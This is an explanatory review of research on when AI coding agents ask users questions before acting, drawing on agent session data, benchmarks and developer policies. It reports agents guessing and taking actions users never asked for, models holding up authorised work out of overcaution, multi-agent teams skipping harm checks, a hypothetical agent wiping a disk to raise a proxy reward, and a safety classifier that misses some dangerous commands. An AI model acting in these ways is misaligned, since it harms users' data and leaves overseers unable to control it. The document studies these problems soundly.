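Companies already sell agents that can stop mid-task to ask the user a question. Most of these agents write software, so most of the measurements come from programming. The language models they run on have usually finished training, and an answer seldom changes anything beyond the current task. Still, these agents' behavior shows when a capable agent chooses to ask during real work.

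### When a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Most of these stops had little to do with danger. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask for test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to request passwords or access in 12%. Only 11% of stops were to ask for approval before acting.

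Complexity is also a poor measure of risk. Renaming a variable in a hundred files is complex but easy to reverse, while deleting a database takes one line. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent could ask at sensible times in nearly all its work and still fail to ask before an irreversible action.

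### Tests that vary the danger

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes directly. They wrote 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. The agents ran without confirmation prompts.

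Greater danger hardly changed what agents did. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. Claude Code, running the small model Haiku 4.5, asked a question in 42.0% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 47.1% when it would spread. The vagueness of the target had a much clearer effect, with more questions at every step. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone does not.

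Many agents guessed anyway. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own coding tool and in 10.5% inside another. All the models in this study were small or are now old.

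Newer models respond more to irreversibility, at least when they judge an action that somebody else proposes. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios were meant to differ in only one feature. For example, a user asks for a clean-up of generated files, and the agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the Trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

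| Change within the pair | Effect on how often models act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user did not ask for this action | −78 to −100 |
| Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to −65 |
| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 |

The wide ranges reflect large differences between models. They are also rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. In the remaining pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 12 points less often when the stakes were higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 acted 100 points less often.

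The same models asked much less often when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. The rate of asking fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways. The acting model has to come up with its own action, and nobody mentions permission. The rate when acting is more relevant to deployed agents.

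Models that judge risk can also be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tells models to require human approval only where an action is materially risky, such as one that is destructive or costly. Pochampally reports that models in this test held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through.

Clear rules help a great deal. When a written policy settled whether to ask, three of the models in *DelegationBench* chose correctly in at least 97% of cases. An owner who writes "ask before permanently deleting anything" can therefore expect the assistant to comply, but she has to think of the rule in advance.

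### How much the answers help

An agent's questions can determine whether it succeeds at a task. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least \$4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, and then builds the software without further help.

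| Model | No questions | With questions | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the software passed every test. Missing requirements lowered that share, and asking questions recovered more than half of the loss. But the agents were instructed to ask, so the experiment doesn't measure whether they would have asked unprompted. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, so an agent that asks only at the start would miss them.

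Agents have also improved quickly at noticing gaps partway through a job. Each task in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides three to five gaps, most of which become visible only after work has begun. Four leading models solved 75–89% of tasks with complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. On Scale Labs' HiL-Bench leaderboard in early December 2026, GPT-5.4, one of the original four, scored about 10, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and the top model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 80. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for finding the gaps without asking irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

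### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This is close to telling the assistant to ask when risk is high, although the passage includes no method for weighing a possible loss against an interruption.

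OpenAI announced a revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should now serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An instruction is then evidence about the goal, much as a written reward is in inverse reward design, and the model still has to judge when that evidence is too weak to act on. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, so the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do.

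Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, and it encourages other developers to do the same. But it opposes rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

### Where the answers go

When a user answers a clarifying question, the answer becomes part of the text the model reads for the rest of the task. The model's parameters do not change, so the user may have to give the same answer again in the next task, as with a confirmation box.

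Some products use other methods to reuse answers. A memory feature saves a note, such as "never delete signed contracts", and adds it to later prompts. The owner can read and correct the note, and a language model may sensibly apply it to a scanned copy of a signed contract. But the note doesn't record how sure the agent should be about cases it doesn't mention, and it helps only if the software retrieves it when it's relevant.

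Claude Code lets users save rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule. Many of these rules allow any program in a given programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. The rules are cruder than a learned reward because they generalise from how a command begins, while a learned reward would generalise from what the owner cares about. If she allows all Python programs so that the agent can run a test, she has also allowed a Python program that deletes her archive.

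A few systems do update their parameters from use. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes one, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit in the Cursor code editor. Cursor retrains the model on whether users accept its suggestions and releases new versions several times a day. In the company's example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for no suggestion. With these rewards, the model should make a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is at least 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

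This is online learning during deployment, and the model also learns when not to interrupt users. But it learns by making suggestions that users reject, which is reasonable only because a bad suggestion wastes just a second or two. It is also rewarded when users accept its suggestions, the kind of signal that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### People who approve almost everything

Asking protects the principal only if she reads the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, the company recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

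The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than on their own projects, so the figure may be too pessimistic. But the test setting doesn't explain as easily why they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A question about a newsletter heading therefore takes a few seconds of the owner's time and also makes her less likely to notice a later question about her contracts.

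In the genie example, when the king always answered correctly, asking was the best choice for any loss above 20. Suppose instead that he approves every good wish but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones. Asking is then best only for losses between about 147 and about 197. The genie does better to grant the wish at once if the loss is smaller, and to do nothing if it is larger.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones. It doesn't prove that they spot dangers in plans, because they may simply prefer a different approach.

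With experience, people also move from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The share of turns users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. Watching works well when mistakes develop slowly, but interrupting is too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

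In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking users to approve each action by default in most Claude Code plans. In auto mode, a separate classifier checks every action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Auto mode ties asking to risk more closely than a prompt for every command does, but its classifier applies general rules about harm and does not learn what a particular owner wants.

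In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) agrees that clicking "OK" every few steps won't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Waiting for answers also slows work down. Anthropic reports that among business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Some of that difference may come from the kind of team that adopts auto mode, but the difference helps explain why companies want their agents to ask less.

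### When nobody owns the question

A team of agents adds another way for a question to go unasked. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below \$1,000, but no program could do both. A hospital would surely want to decide for itself which target to relax.

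The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest.

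Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it did harm, and try to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker in the news task. Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not eliminate this difference in the sepsis task, perhaps because a programmer who never runs the whole system has no concerns to report. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

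The study measured checking, not whether agents asked a person, and it covered only Claude models. But the same problem could affect a team of agents managing an office. One agent might move files and another might empty the old folders, each confident about its own part, while neither considers whether a copy of the contracts survives.

### Missing facts and mistaken goals

Most of these results concern task success and provide little evidence about severe misalignment. Trinh and colleagues designed every gap so that an agent could not finish the task without filling it. An agent with a wrong reward may have no such gap to fill. If its proxy reward is the amount of free disk space, it can maximize that reward by wiping the disk, and it needs no further information to do so. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on *HiL-Bench* and still wipe the disk without asking.

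The tests by Ji and colleagues and by Pochampally come closer, because they vary the harm a mistake would do. But the typical failure is still one bad guess about an instruction, such as deleting the wrong branch. The three-state example was dangerous because the agent searched for the plan that scores highest on a faulty reward, and the agents in these tests don't do that.

Records of real use contain more serious accidents. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, and the users who chose each mode may have been doing different work. But they show that agents still cause serious harm that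 users didn't explicitly request, even when a person approves their actions.

A more direct test would place an agent in a realistic simulated office and give it a clear, complete instruction that would cause a disaster if followed literally. Researchers could increase the loss, keep everything else the same, and count how often the agent asked before the irreversible step. An agent that asks only about missing facts would ask equally often at every level of loss.
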